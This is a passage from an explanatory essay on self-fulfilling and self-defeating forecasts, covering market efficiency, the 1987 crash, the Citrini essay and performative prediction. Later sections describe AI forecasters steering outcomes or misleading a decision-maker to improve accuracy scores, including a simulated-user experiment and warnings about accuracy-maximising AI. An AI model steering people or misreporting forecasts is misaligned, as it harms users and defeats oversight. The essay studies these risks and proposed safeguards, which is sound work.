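A forecast can reduce a shock by making people act before it arrives. Suppose traders forecast a poor wheat harvest. They buy wheat now and store it, so the price rises from £200 a tonne to £230 and people use a little less. When the harvest fails, the traders sell their stocks, and the price peaks at £250 instead of the £300 it would have reached without the forecast.

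Soros agrees that this sort of self-correction is more common than self-reinforcement, but he thinks self-reinforcement causes the biggest movements. The main question is whether well-informed traders can stop a boom once it has started. Betting against a boom is dangerous because a trader who bets on the crash two years early may run out of money before it comes.

The efficient market hypothesis is the strongest form of the view that trading removes error. In the economist Eugene Fama's version, prices always "fully reflect all available information". Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, showed that this can't be quite right if information costs anything. If prices revealed everything, a trader who paid for research would do no better than one who just looked at the price, so nobody would pay for it. But without any research, prices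 would reveal nothing, and someone could profit by doing some. Prices therefore have to contain some error to reward the traders who find it.

In their model, part of an asset's future return is discoverable at a cost c, and the rest is pure chance. Traders who pay learn the discoverable part and trade on it, which moves the price. The others try to infer it from the price, but they can't do so exactly, because the supply of the asset also varies at random. Traders keep switching between the two groups until neither does better. As long as some traders pay and others don't, the share of the discoverable information that the price reveals is

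ρ² = 1 − (e²ᵃᶜ − 1)/n

where ρ² is the squared correlation between the price and the discoverable part, a is how much traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of the discoverable part divided by that of the part due to chance. The table shows what happens as research gets cheaper, with a and n both equal to 1 and a small amount of random variation in supply.

| Cost of information | Discoverable information in the price | Traders who pay for it |
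| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 51% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 89% | 21% |
| 0.005 | 99% | 70% |

AI forecasting makes research cheaper, which moves a market down this table. So the argument that some error must remain doesn't imply that the error will be large. The number of people trading for random reasons doesn't affect the size of the error, because a noisier market attracts just enough extra research to cancel out the noise.

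Grossman and Stiglitz also found that trading nearly stops when almost everyone is informed, since people who agree about what an asset is worth have little reason to trade it. In such a market, a large investor who suddenly needed cash might have to accept a very low price, so prices that are accurate on most days could still move sharply.

### How fast profits disappear

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, measured what happens to a forecast once traders read about it. They collected 97 features of companies that academic studies had found to predict share returns, such as a recent rise in the share price. For most of these features, they calculated the return from buying the most promising fifth of shares and betting against the least promising fifth. They then compared returns during the years covered by the original study, between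 those years and publication, and after publication.

The average return was 0.58% a month in the years the original studies covered. It was 26% lower between the end of those years and publication, and 58% lower after publication. Researchers who search through enough data will find some patterns that are flukes, and these vanish in new data. Flukes explain at most the 26% drop, because some traders will have seen early drafts of the studies. The other 32 percentage points are therefore a minimum estimate of how much publication reduced the returns.

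Other evidence suggests that traders were responsible. After publication, they traded the shares more and placed more bets against those the study had marked as poor investments. Returns also fell most for shares that were easy to trade. These forecasts were partly self-defeating because they made prices more accurate, as Friedman would have expected. However, McLean and Pontiff could rule out that the returns had disappeared.

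Astral Codex Ten reports a faster example from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events. A start-up founder claims that his AI trading bot turned $35 into $2 million there in seven months. At the same rate, another seven months would have produced over $100 billion. The founder said this was impossible because his AI had already made the easy profits and rivals with similar systems had begun to compete for the rest. The figures are his own, and founders whose bots lost money have less reason to publicise their results. But his account fits Grossman and Stiglitz's theory well, because the bot profited by correcting prices, which used up its own opportunities.

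### A formula that came true for a while

A forecast can also change a market by giving traders a shared idea of the right price. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price by a set date. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton published a formula for what an option should cost. That cost depends on the option's terms, the interest rate, and the share's current price and volatility, or how much its price varies.

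Black and Scholes found that their option-pricing formula matched prices in New York only approximately, and the fit was worse on the Chicago options exchange, which opened in 1973. By the second half of the 1970s, the gap between the formula and Chicago prices was too small to matter. MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and Its Worlds*, argues that the formula helped to make itself true. Black sold traders sheets of theoretical prices, which they used to sell options that looked too expensive and buy ones that looked too cheap. The formula also made options respectable. A lawyer for the exchange recalled that after the formula arrived, he never again heard anyone call options gambling.

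Some of the formula's assumptions also came true. One was that traders could borrow freely to buy shares. American rules restricted such borrowing, but regulators later exempted professional options dealers who held roughly the number of shares given by the formula.

To test the formula, economists work backwards from an option's price to the volatility it implies. All options on the same share with the same end date should imply the same volatility, and for about a decade they nearly did. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6%. On the formula's assumptions, the probability of that day's fall in one major share-index contract was about 10⁻¹⁶⁰. Since the crash, options with different fixed prices have implied different volatilities, a pattern that traders call the skew.

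The formula may have contributed to the crash. Many funds had bought "portfolio insurance", a strategy based on the formula that required them to sell more and more share-index contracts as prices fell. An article on Today in the Markets describes this as sensible with only a few users but dangerous on a large scale. Suppose that each 1% fall leads insured funds to sell enough to cause a further fall of k%. An initial fall of s% then grows to

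s + sk + sk² + … = s/(1 − k)

A 4% fall becomes 4.4% if few funds use the strategy and k is 0.1, but 20% if many do and k is 0.8. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how a rule that protects one fund can endanger the market when many funds follow it.

MacKenzie and Bamford, in *Counterperformativity*, use the crash as their main example of a model whose use undermines its own assumptions. Portfolio insurance relied on share prices moving fairly smoothly, but its users' selling made them fall abruptly. The damage nearly spread much further. According to MacKenzie (2006), *An Engine, Not a Camera*, traders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, a market for share-index contracts, owed one another twenty times the normal amount that evening, and a bank chairman agreed to cover the last few hundred million dollars only three minutes before trading was due to start.

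Traders may instead have been slowly learning the correct price, but MacKenzie replies that the formula would then have stayed accurate, and that the skew is too large for the risk of another crash to explain fully. *Option Markets Implied Volatility* (Mixon, 2009) compares modern option prices with those from before the formula existed and finds the skew in both eras. Mixon concludes that modern models have brought the level of prices much closer to theory but have not fundamentally changed how traders price options. The decade with little skew then looks like a temporary effect of the formula, which supports part of MacKenzie's argument but makes the formula's influence seem shallower.

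### When better public information does harm

An accurate forecast can leave people worse off even if it doesn't change the event. The economist Jack Hirshleifer explained how in 1971. Suppose Ann and Ben farm on opposite banks of a river, each with a crop worth £100,000. A flood will destroy exactly one of the crops, and both farmers are equally likely to lose theirs. They agree to split the surviving crop, so each is sure of £50,000.

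Suppose that a perfect public forecast of the flood arrives before they sign the agreement. If it shows that Ben's side will flood, Ann has no reason to sign, and she keeps £100,000 while he gets nothing. Before the forecast, each had an even chance of being in either position. If they dislike risk, both would have voted against having the forecast, because it prevents them from insuring each other.

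The forecast can harm Ann and Ben only if it arrives before they sign. The harm also depends on whether anyone can use the warning. Suppose each farmer's wellbeing is proportional to the square root of their money, a simple way of representing dislike of risk. The forecast then makes them better off on average, even without insurance, if it lets the unlucky farmer save more than about £17,000 of the crop. In the hurricane studies, people could use forecasts to protect their homes. A forecast of who will develop an incurable illness is closer to Hirshleifer's case, since it can ruin the market for insurance without preventing any illness.

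Hirshleifer also pointed out that early knowledge can be worth far more to its owner than to society. A trader who learns about a wheat harvest an hour before everyone else may make a fortune, but the harvest will be no larger. If firms spend billions on AI to be slightly faster than their rivals, much of that money may only move profits from one firm to another.

In 2002, Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin described another way public information can do harm. Traders care about what an asset is worth, but also about what other traders will think it is worth, because they may want to resell it. A public forecast helps them guess what others think, since everyone has seen it, so they rely on it more than its accuracy justifies.

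In Morris and Shin's model, each trader aims at a weighted average of the asset's true value, with weight 1 − r, and other traders' average estimate, with weight r. Each combines a private estimate with the public forecast. Let α be the precision of the public forecast and β that of the private estimate, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. The weight that traders give to the public forecast is

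α/(α + (1 − r)β)

whereas someone who cared only about the truth would give it a weight of α/(α + β). The table shows the results when r is 0.75 and β is 1.

| Precision of public forecast | Weight justified by accuracy | Weight traders give it | Trader's average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No forecast | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 11% | 33% | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 33% | 67% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 0.68 |
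| 4 | 80% | 94% | 0.22 |

A poor public forecast does harm, and a slightly better one can do more harm, because traders pay more attention to it. Many economists took this as an argument against central banks publishing their forecasts. Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that the model mostly supports publishing them. Slightly improving a public forecast can do harm only if the forecast is less than an eighth as precise as the private estimates. If it is at least as precise as they are, publishing it is always better than publishing nothing. Central banks' forecasts are seldom bad enough to do harm by this standard, and superhuman AI forecasts would presumably be much better.

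### Traders who use the same model

Svensson's reply is convincing about individual traders' errors, but a market price depends on traders' combined views, and errors that everyone shares do not cancel out. Suppose 100 analysts value a share independently, and each is typically wrong by £10. Some guess too high and others too low, so their average is typically wrong by only about £1 (10/√100). If they all switch to the same AI system, which is typically wrong by £3, each analyst becomes much more accurate, but the typical error of their average valuation rises from about £1 to £3.

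The analysts could avoid this by continuing to do their own research and combining it with the AI's valuation, but each has little reason to, because most of the benefit of a more accurate price goes to other people.

Shared methods can also lead traders to sell at the same time. McLean and Pontiff found that after a predictor was published, its returns moved more closely with those of other published predictors and less closely with those of unpublished ones. One explanation they suggest is that the same sophisticated traders had started to use all the published predictors. In August 2007, many funds that traded by computer lost heavily within a few days, although the overall market was fairly calm. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo concluded that one or more large funds had probably sold quickly, causing losses at others that held similar shares.

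The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that AI could have this effect on a larger scale if firms that relied on similar models took similar positions and reacted alike in a crisis. At the time, the Bank had not seen this happen in the market.

Experiments provide some reassurance about herding, in which traders copy each other instead of acting on their own information. In 2025, the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated well-known herding studies with language models in place of human traders. Traders in these studies get a private clue about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. The models relied more on their own clues and followed the crowd less than people do, although they did follow it in some versions that told them to maximise profit.

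Traders can also end up on the same side without copying one another. In the experiment, each model got its own clue, so models that ignored the crowd could still disagree. In a real market, thousands of copies of a model might independently reach the same conclusion from the same news, so ignoring the crowd would not help much. Firms would need different models or different information, and it is unclear how different two leading AI models are when both have learned from much the same text.

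### The Citrini scenario and the fall in share prices

In February 2026 a scenario about AI may have moved the whole American stock market. On Sunday 22 February, the investment research firm Citrini Research and its co-author Alap Shah published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written as if in June 2028. In the story, as Lichtenberg (2026) summarises it in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, companies replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI. The workers stop spending and default on their mortgages, unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500 share index falls by 38%.

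The next day, the Dow lost over 800 points and only 27% of stocks rose. *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down* (DePorre, 2026) called the essay the main reason for the selling, even though the essay had clearly stated that it was not a prediction. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested more cautiously that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

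The timing is consistent with the essay contributing to the fall, but doesn't show how much it contributed. The market was closed when the essay came out, so Monday's prices reflected a weekend of news. According to TheStreet Pro, the financial media spent most of that day blaming President Trump's attempts to preserve his tariffs. Investors were also already nervous about AI. Fortune (2026) reports that another essay, published earlier in the month by the AI executive Matt Shumer, had warned office workers to be afraid and reached 85 million views.

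Comparing companies that the essay named with similar companies that it did not would give better evidence. Tariff news should have affected both groups about equally, so if the named companies fell further, the essay would be a likely cause. But the comparison would miss any effect on the market as a whole. The faulty election forecast that moved bond yields in 2018 is cleaner evidence that a forecast can move prices, because the sudden change came from a fault in a computer model.

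The essay could have caused much of the fall even if investors didn't believe it. As in Morris and Shin's model, a trader who thought it was nonsense might still have sold, expecting others to take it seriously. The trading firm Citadel Securities soon published a rebuttal, pointing out that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year before. It also argued that replacing office workers on such a scale would need far more computing power, which would raise the price of computing and make human workers competitive again.

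A one-day fall in share prices also doesn't make the scenario self-fulfilling. Lower prices would have to help cause the layoffs and defaults it describes, for example by pressuring companies to cut their wage bills.

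## Forecasting systems that learn from outcomes they influence

A company that runs a forecasting system publishes new forecasts every day, whereas an essay like Citrini's comes out once. The company also regularly retrains the system on what happened next. If many people act on the forecasts, the new training data partly reflect the effects of earlier forecasts. With retraining, the system might then settle on forecasts that come true, or swing from one error to another. It might also score well because its forecasts make events easier to predict.

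The theory of such systems is called performative prediction, after its founding paper by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020). In one of their examples, a bank's model rates a loan applicant as risky, so the bank charges a high interest rate. The high payments make the customer more likely to default, and a default then looks like evidence that the model was right.

### Stable models and optimal models

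Ordinary machine learning treats the data as given, but here they depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) is the distribution of people and outcomes that results when the bank uses that model. The performative risk is the model's average error on the data it gives rise to:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

where z is one case, such as a customer and whether they defaulted, and ℓ is the loss, a measure of error such as the squared gap between forecast and outcome.

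A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that this one produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it would itself produce, and a model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk.

To see the difference, suppose a model forecasts each pupil's chance of passing an exam, and teachers give more help to pupils with higher forecasts. Half the pupils are strong and half are weak. If the model gave every pupil a 50% chance, 70% of the strong pupils and 30% of the weak ones would pass. For every 10 percentage points a forecast is above or below 50%, the pupil's chance of passing rises or falls by 2 points. The mathematics is the same as in the biased coin example in Perdomo and colleagues' paper.

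| Model | Strong pupils: forecast | Strong pupils: pass rate | Weak pupils: forecast | Weak pupils: pass rate | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% for everyone | 50% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 0.250 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 17% | 23% | 0.183 |

The stable model is perfectly calibrated, but the optimal model gets a better score by exaggerating, which makes the results more certain. A model can reduce error in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning (fitting current conditions better) and steering (changing those conditions to match its forecasts). If the school replaced the stable model with the optimal one, the fit to current conditions would get worse by 0.007, but steering would improve the score by 0.011.

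Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for suitable loss functions, stable and optimal models must lie close together if the model has little influence on outcomes. The two can be far apart when that influence is strong.

### When retraining settles down

Suppose a system forecasts a single number, θ, and the outcome then averages 10 + aθ. The coefficient a could be positive for viewing times on a video platform that promotes videos with high forecasts, so that people watch them for longer, and negative for delays on a road that drivers avoid when the forecast is bad. The forecast that minimises squared error on the latest data is their average, so each retraining replaces θ with 10 + aθ. The table starts from 10, which would be the right forecast if nobody reacted to it.

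| Forecast | a = 0.5 | a = −0.5 | a = −1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 15 | 5 | −5 |
| Third | 17.5 | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Fourth | 18.75 | 6.25 | −16.25 |
| Fifth | 19.38 | 6.88 | 34.38 |
| Self-consistent forecast, 10/(1 − a) | 20 | 6.67 | 4 |

Retraining converges to 10/(1 − a) when a lies between −1 and 1. When a is −1.5, a forecast of 4 minutes is still self-consistent, but retraining moves away from it, just as republishing the latest result did in the election example. Because delays can't be negative, forecasts on a real road would alternate between 10 minutes, which would empty the road, and 0, which would fill it again.

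Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem extends this to models with many settings. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can shift when the model's settings change by one unit. Strong convexity, γ, is how steeply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and a larger γ means that the best model moves less when the data shift. Smoothness, β, is how much a shift in the data can change the slope of the loss, and a larger β means that the best model can move further. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the single-number case, γ and β are both 2 and ε is the absolute value of a, so this factor is below 1 when a lies between −1 and 1, which is the same condition as before.

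If any of the theorem's assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. The loss of a large neural network is not strongly convex in its settings, so the theorem does not directly cover modern AI. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later work that relaxes this requirement by measuring sensitivity to a model's predictions instead of its settings. The theorem also assumes that people always react to the same model in the same way, which is a strong assumption to make about a society over decades.

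### Stable signals under strong influence

The theorem covers only weak influence, and a superhuman forecaster with a billion users would probably have a strong one. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can still converge if part of the outcome does not depend on the model. For a video, the stable signal might be its quality. The average viewing time is then

s + aθ

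where s is the part due to quality, θ is the forecast and a is the strength of the platform's influence. This is the single-number case again, except that s differs from video to video.

Suppose that a is 3, and that s is 10 minutes for a good video and 5 for a mediocre one. Ordinary retraining sends the good video's forecast from 10 to 40, then 130, then 400. Hardt's remedy is regularisation, a standard technique that adds a penalty of δθ² to the loss and so discourages large forecasts. Each retraining now replaces θ with (s + aθ)/(1 + δ), and the theorem says that this converges to

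s/(1 + δ − a)

whenever the size of a is less than 1 + δ. With δ = 6, the forecasts settle at 2.5 minutes for the good video and 1.25 for the mediocre one. Quality pushes the forecast in the same direction every time, while each retraining shrinks any error left over from the starting forecast to three-sevenths of its size.

But the forecasts are badly wrong. People watch the good video for 10 + 3 × 2.5 = 17.5 minutes, seven times as long as forecast. The system is right that the good video deserves twice as much viewing as the other, and Hardt acknowledges that only the rankings are reliable, not the absolute numbers. That may be enough for a platform that only has to decide which video to show first. The platform can also correct its forecasts privately by multiplying them by seven. But if it used the corrected figure of 17.5 to promote the video, people would watch for 62.5 minutes.

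When only the ranking matters, a platform can instead rescale all its forecasts to a fixed overall size after each retraining. Hardt proves that this recovers the ranking by quality, though slowly, however strong the forecasts' positive influence on outcomes is. If the ranking accounts for 90% of clicks and quality for 10%, each round removes at least a tenth of the remaining error, so 22 rounds remove about nine-tenths of the initial error.

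The result depends on promotion affecting all videos alike. The good video might gain nothing from promotion (a = 0), while the mediocre one has a sensational title and gains a lot (a = 5). With δ = 6, the forecasts then settle at 10/7 (about 1.4) for the good video and 5/2 (2.5) for the mediocre one, so the mediocre video ranks first. Hardt covers this case and notes that the ranking need not follow the stable signal.

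For forecasts of public events, the main question is how much of the outcome is independent of the forecast. Much of an epidemic's course is independent, because the biology of the virus doesn't depend on what anyone predicts, but very little of a run on a sound bank is. The bank's reaction curve, which plots the outcome against the forecast, is also S-shaped, so several different forecasts could each prove correct if published. A straight line allows at most one such forecast, unless it lies exactly on the diagonal, where the outcome always equals the forecast.

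Hardt also shows how to calculate the self-consistent forecast without further retraining. In the column for a = −1.5, the first three forecasts were 10, −5 and 17.5, so the changes were −15 and 22.5. The second change divided by the first is −1.5, which is a, and the forecaster can use it to calculate that forecast, which is 4. With real data the ratio is only an estimate, and *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) develops methods for calculating margins of error for results like this. If people's reactions change between rounds, the forecaster can no longer use the ratio to find a.

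Learning may also become harder as a forecasting system's influence grows. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study what an app can learn about all its potential users from its current ones when both groups react to its predictions. In the worst case, current users behave as predicted and everyone else does the opposite, so the predictions look accurate in the app's data but are wrong for everyone outside it. The researchers conclude that there is a fundamental trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

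Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train partly on text written by their predecessors. If each new training set is 90% machine-written and 10% fresh human text, the difference from human text shrinks by a tenth each round. If developers instead keep all the old text and add to it in the same proportions, the difference shrinks roughly as t to the power −0.1, where t is the number of rounds, so halving it means multiplying the number of rounds by about a thousand. These results assume unlimited data, perfect training and human text that stays the same, although people who read a lot of machine-written text may start to write like it.

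### A stable model is not a stable society

In all these results, stability means that retraining no longer changes the model. A model can be stable in this sense whether society is doing well or badly, as long as people keep reacting in the same way. The 100% forecast that ruins a sound bank is stable. In the school, the stable model cuts weak pupils' pass rate from 30% to 25%, and each year's results match its forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that result from using such a model never contradict it.

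A retrained system can also track a society that never settles. Hardt shows that when conditions repeat in a cycle, sufficiently regularised retraining leads to forecasts that do the same. Convergence is therefore not evidence that booms and busts have ended or that institutions will last.

### Why rewards for accuracy can encourage steering

Suppose that a port faces a possible strike, and that 50% and 95% are both self-consistent forecasts of it. When a trusted system publishes 95%, shippers divert their cargo and the union prepares, so a strike really does become 95% likely. If p is the published probability and q is the true probability after publication, the expected Brier score is

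q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The second term is the forecaster's error, which is zero for both forecasts. The first term depends only on how uncertain the event is, and falls from 0.25 when the probability is 50% to 0.0475 when it is 95%. Rewarding accuracy therefore favours the forecast that makes a strike almost certain, whatever the dockers, the shippers and the public want.

A forecaster can score better by steering outcomes even when only one forecast is self-consistent. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues study strictly proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, which give honest forecasts the best expected score when forecasts don't influence outcomes. They prove that for every such rule, there are cases where people react only mildly and only one forecast is self-consistent, but another forecast scores better.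 The school example is one such case. Under fairly general assumptions about how people react, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it gives some outcome zero probability.

They also limit how large the error can be. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast satisfies

|p − q| ≤ L × |p − ½|

where L is the steepest slope of the reaction curve. In the school, L is 0.2 and the forecast for strong pupils is 33 points above 50%, so the error can be at most 6.7 points, which is exactly what it is. The error is therefore small if people barely react or if the forecast is close to 50%. For events with five possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random reaction patterns. The average error was about as large as a forecast that is seven points too high on one outcome and seven too low on another.

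For yes-or-no events, a different scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, but it must reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds but only a few cents near a half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) had already found that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model of yes-or-no forecasts with audits.

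### Would a trained system actually steer?

An incentive matters only if training responds to it, and ordinary retraining does not respond to this one. Retraining selects the model that best fits the latest data, without accounting for how a different model would have changed those data. In the school example, it therefore leads to the stable model rather than the optimal one. When there are several self-consistent forecasts, as in the bank example, the starting point determines which one retraining reaches, so retraining has no general tendency to lead to the most predictable outcome.

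*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways steering could arise anyway. A system might search for the forecast with the highest expected score and include each forecast's effects in the calculation. A system trained only on historical data might keep pursuing accuracy once it can influence events. Selection could also produce steering without any planning by the system, for instance if developers keep the models with the best records and customers abandon the rest. If one of ten rival systems happens to publish forecasts that make strikes more certain, it will have a better record than the other nine, even if nobody intended this.

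The period over which a system tries to be accurate also matters. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that an AI that maximised its long-term accuracy would have reason to make the world more predictable. Such a system might accept a worse score today to get easier questions next year. Hudson mentions the extreme version of this worry, that the system could have reason to kill people because dead people are much more predictable than living ones.

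Hudson's experiment shows what happens when training responds to the incentive to steer users towards predictable results. Small neural networks forecast the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated user relied on the forecasts to choose one. Hudson deliberately let the training take account of how each forecast affected the user's choice. The networks became accurate about the actions the user took but less accurate about actions in general, because they steered the user towards actions with predictable results. The user's gains stopped growing early. The experiment shows that steering can harm users, but not how likely steering is when training isn't deliberately set up to allow it.

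The evidence on language models is less direct. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) reports that a language model became more accurate after training on its own forecasts of questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The questions had already resolved, so the forecasts could not affect the answers, and the training did not reward influencing them. Training on live questions would be different if traders followed the model, because its forecasts could then move prices. A good test would place a language model in a simulated market, reward it for accuracy, and check whether it learned to give forecasts that made prices more predictable.

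### Changing what the forecaster is rewarded for

One remedy is to ask for conditional forecasts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing if the forecast of Covid cases is high. No single forecast can be right, for the same reason as in the riot example, but a forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it. Both predictions stay correct after publication, provided the forecast affects cases only through the government's decision.

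A forecaster can improve its expected score by misleading the decision-maker about the option it wants rejected. Suppose a minister will adopt whichever of two policies has the better forecast. Policy A has a 50% chance of success and policy B has 25%. An honest forecaster leads the minister to choose A and expects a Brier score of 0.25. A dishonest one gives A only 20%, so the minister chooses B. Its honest 25% forecast for B has an expected score of 0.1875, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. The false forecast for A is never tested because the minister doesn't try A.

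Hudson would use two forecasters and score each by how much more accurate it is than the other. Both forecast the same event, so its uncertainty cancels out and neither gains from making it more predictable. The minister uses the more favourable forecast for each policy. If one forecaster gives A 20% and the other honestly gives it 50%, the minister chooses A and the dishonest forecaster loses by 0.09. In Hudson's experiment, this kind of competition prevented steering and removed it from networks that had already learned it. However, the proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, and the scoring gives them only a weak reason to be honest about policies that the minister rejects. The list of policies must also be detailed, because a forecast can still influence anything the list leaves open.

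Boeken and colleagues propose to score only the error, (p − q)², and ignore the uncertainty. Nobody observes q, but a scorer can sometimes estimate the error without it. For instance, if the same forecast applies to two independent and otherwise identical cases with outcomes o₁ and o₂, the product (p − o₁)(p − o₂) equals (p − q)² on average. This is practical for a hospital but not for a national election. Their other solution ties the forecaster's score to how well things turn out for the user, so somebody has to write down what the user wants.

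### Forecasters with no stake in the outcome

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle", which forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answer. On a small, random share of occasions, the operators hide the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later scores it against events to set the oracle's reward. On all other occasions, people read the answer but the oracle gets no reward, so it can't increase its reward by influencing them.

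However, the oracle's forecasts are wrong when people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When people saw a forecast, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have made plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The self-consistent forecast for that company, which would have come true when published, was 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

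The oracle also learns only from the hidden answers, so a government that used one to forecast wars would have to go without some forecasts, chosen at random, and would need centuries to collect a useful number of scores. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version that hides answers only inside the system's own model of the world. This version withholds no real forecasts, but its answers are only as accurate as the model is about a world without them.

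*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes removing the reward for influence from training. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and the consequences of its forecasts never affect its training or the choice of a successor. It can still predict the effects of its own answers, but training gives it no reason to prefer some effects to others. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The proof does not cover honest mistakes or misuse of the forecasts, and part of the design is specified only as requirements, without an algorithm. Applied strictly, this restriction on feedback would also prevent the predictor from learning from its own record how people react to its forecasts, which is the information a public forecaster most needs.

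Even a disinterested system has to choose between forecasts when several are self-consistent, meaning that each would be accurate if announced. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Investors will see the answer, and 10%, 80% or 90% would each prove accurate if the system gave it. Whichever number it gives, the system makes a decision about her company that she didn't ask it to make. Bengio and colleagues leave such choices to separate software with explicit rules that people can audit.

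Heitzig proposes that the system report a range, fixed in advance by a mathematical rule. In simple cases, the range runs from the chance of success with no forecast to the self-consistent forecast that repeated questioning would reach. If the start-up's chance was 30% without a forecast and repeated questioning led to 10%, the system would report 10% to 30%. This range excludes 90%, which is also a self-consistent forecast. Another version of the rule includes every self-consistent forecast, but the range would then be at least as wide as 10% to 90%, which would not help the founder much.

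### Limiting one forecaster's reach

It may be simpler to limit how much any one forecaster can change. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure of this called performative power. It is the largest average change in people's behaviour or circumstances that a firm could cause by any of a given set of actions, such as changing its forecasts:

P = max over actions f of (1/N) Σ E[distance(zᵤ, zᵤ(f))]

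where N is the number of people, zᵤ describes person u as things stand, and zᵤ(f) describes the same person if the firm takes action f. Under suitable conditions, the most that a firm can gain by steering is proportional to P. A firm with no performative power can improve its forecasts only by learning.

In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and tailoring forecasts to individuals increases that power. Two firms that offer identical services have none, because if either tried to exploit its position, its customers would switch to the other. This suggests that competition could protect people from being steered, but real services are rarely identical, and people have good reason to all use the most accurate forecaster.

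Competition does less to weaken the feedback itself. If five firms share the drivers equally on the road with a = −1.5, each firm's forecast has an influence of only −0.3. If one firm retrains while the others keep their forecasts fixed, its forecasts settle down. But if all five start from the same forecast and retrain on the same traffic data, their forecasts move together. Their combined influence is still −1.5, so the road alternates between empty and jammed, as it did with one firm.

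## Warnings that prevent what they predict

In the 1980s, scientists warned that chemicals in fridges and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer and would cause many more cases of skin cancer. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase the chemicals out, and the worst of the damage never came. Someone who judged the warning only by what happened would call it wrong, even though it helped prevent the damage.

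A very accurate, trusted forecaster would issue many warnings like this one, and its record would look worse with each disaster they prevented. If people then stopped listening, they would fail to prevent the next disaster. Forecasting might stabilise a society for a few years and then lose the trust it depends on.

### The prophet's paradox

The economist Alex Tabarrok calls this the prophet's paradox. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet’s Paradox* (2025) states that "the more the prophet is believed beforehand, the less they are credited afterward". People blame the captain of the Titanic for hitting the iceberg, but few would have praised him for steering round it. One critic of Tabarrok's work even cited the ozone warnings as exaggerated.

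Tabarrok worries most about the effect on politicians, who get more credit for handling emergencies than for preventing them. The best evidence is a 2009 study by Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, who found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Britain's COVID-19 inquiry found that the country's pandemic plans had concentrated on coping with a disease's effects instead of stopping its spread.

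*Damned if you do, damned if you don't* (2025) describes how France became one of the best-prepared countries in the world for a pandemic, then gave up the effort after the 2009 swine flu. The French government had ordered 94 million doses of vaccine for that outbreak but vaccinated fewer than one person in ten. France is a less clear example of a disaster averted, because swine flu turned out to be mild and the warning was mostly a false alarm. But voters often can't tell a false alarm from a disaster averted, which is part of Tabarrok's point.

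Tabarrok's *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) recommends measures that could work with the politicians we have, because he doesn't expect better leaders to solve the problem. The measures include testing sewage for viruses, developing vaccines in advance and setting up prediction markets.

### Reasons to doubt the paradox

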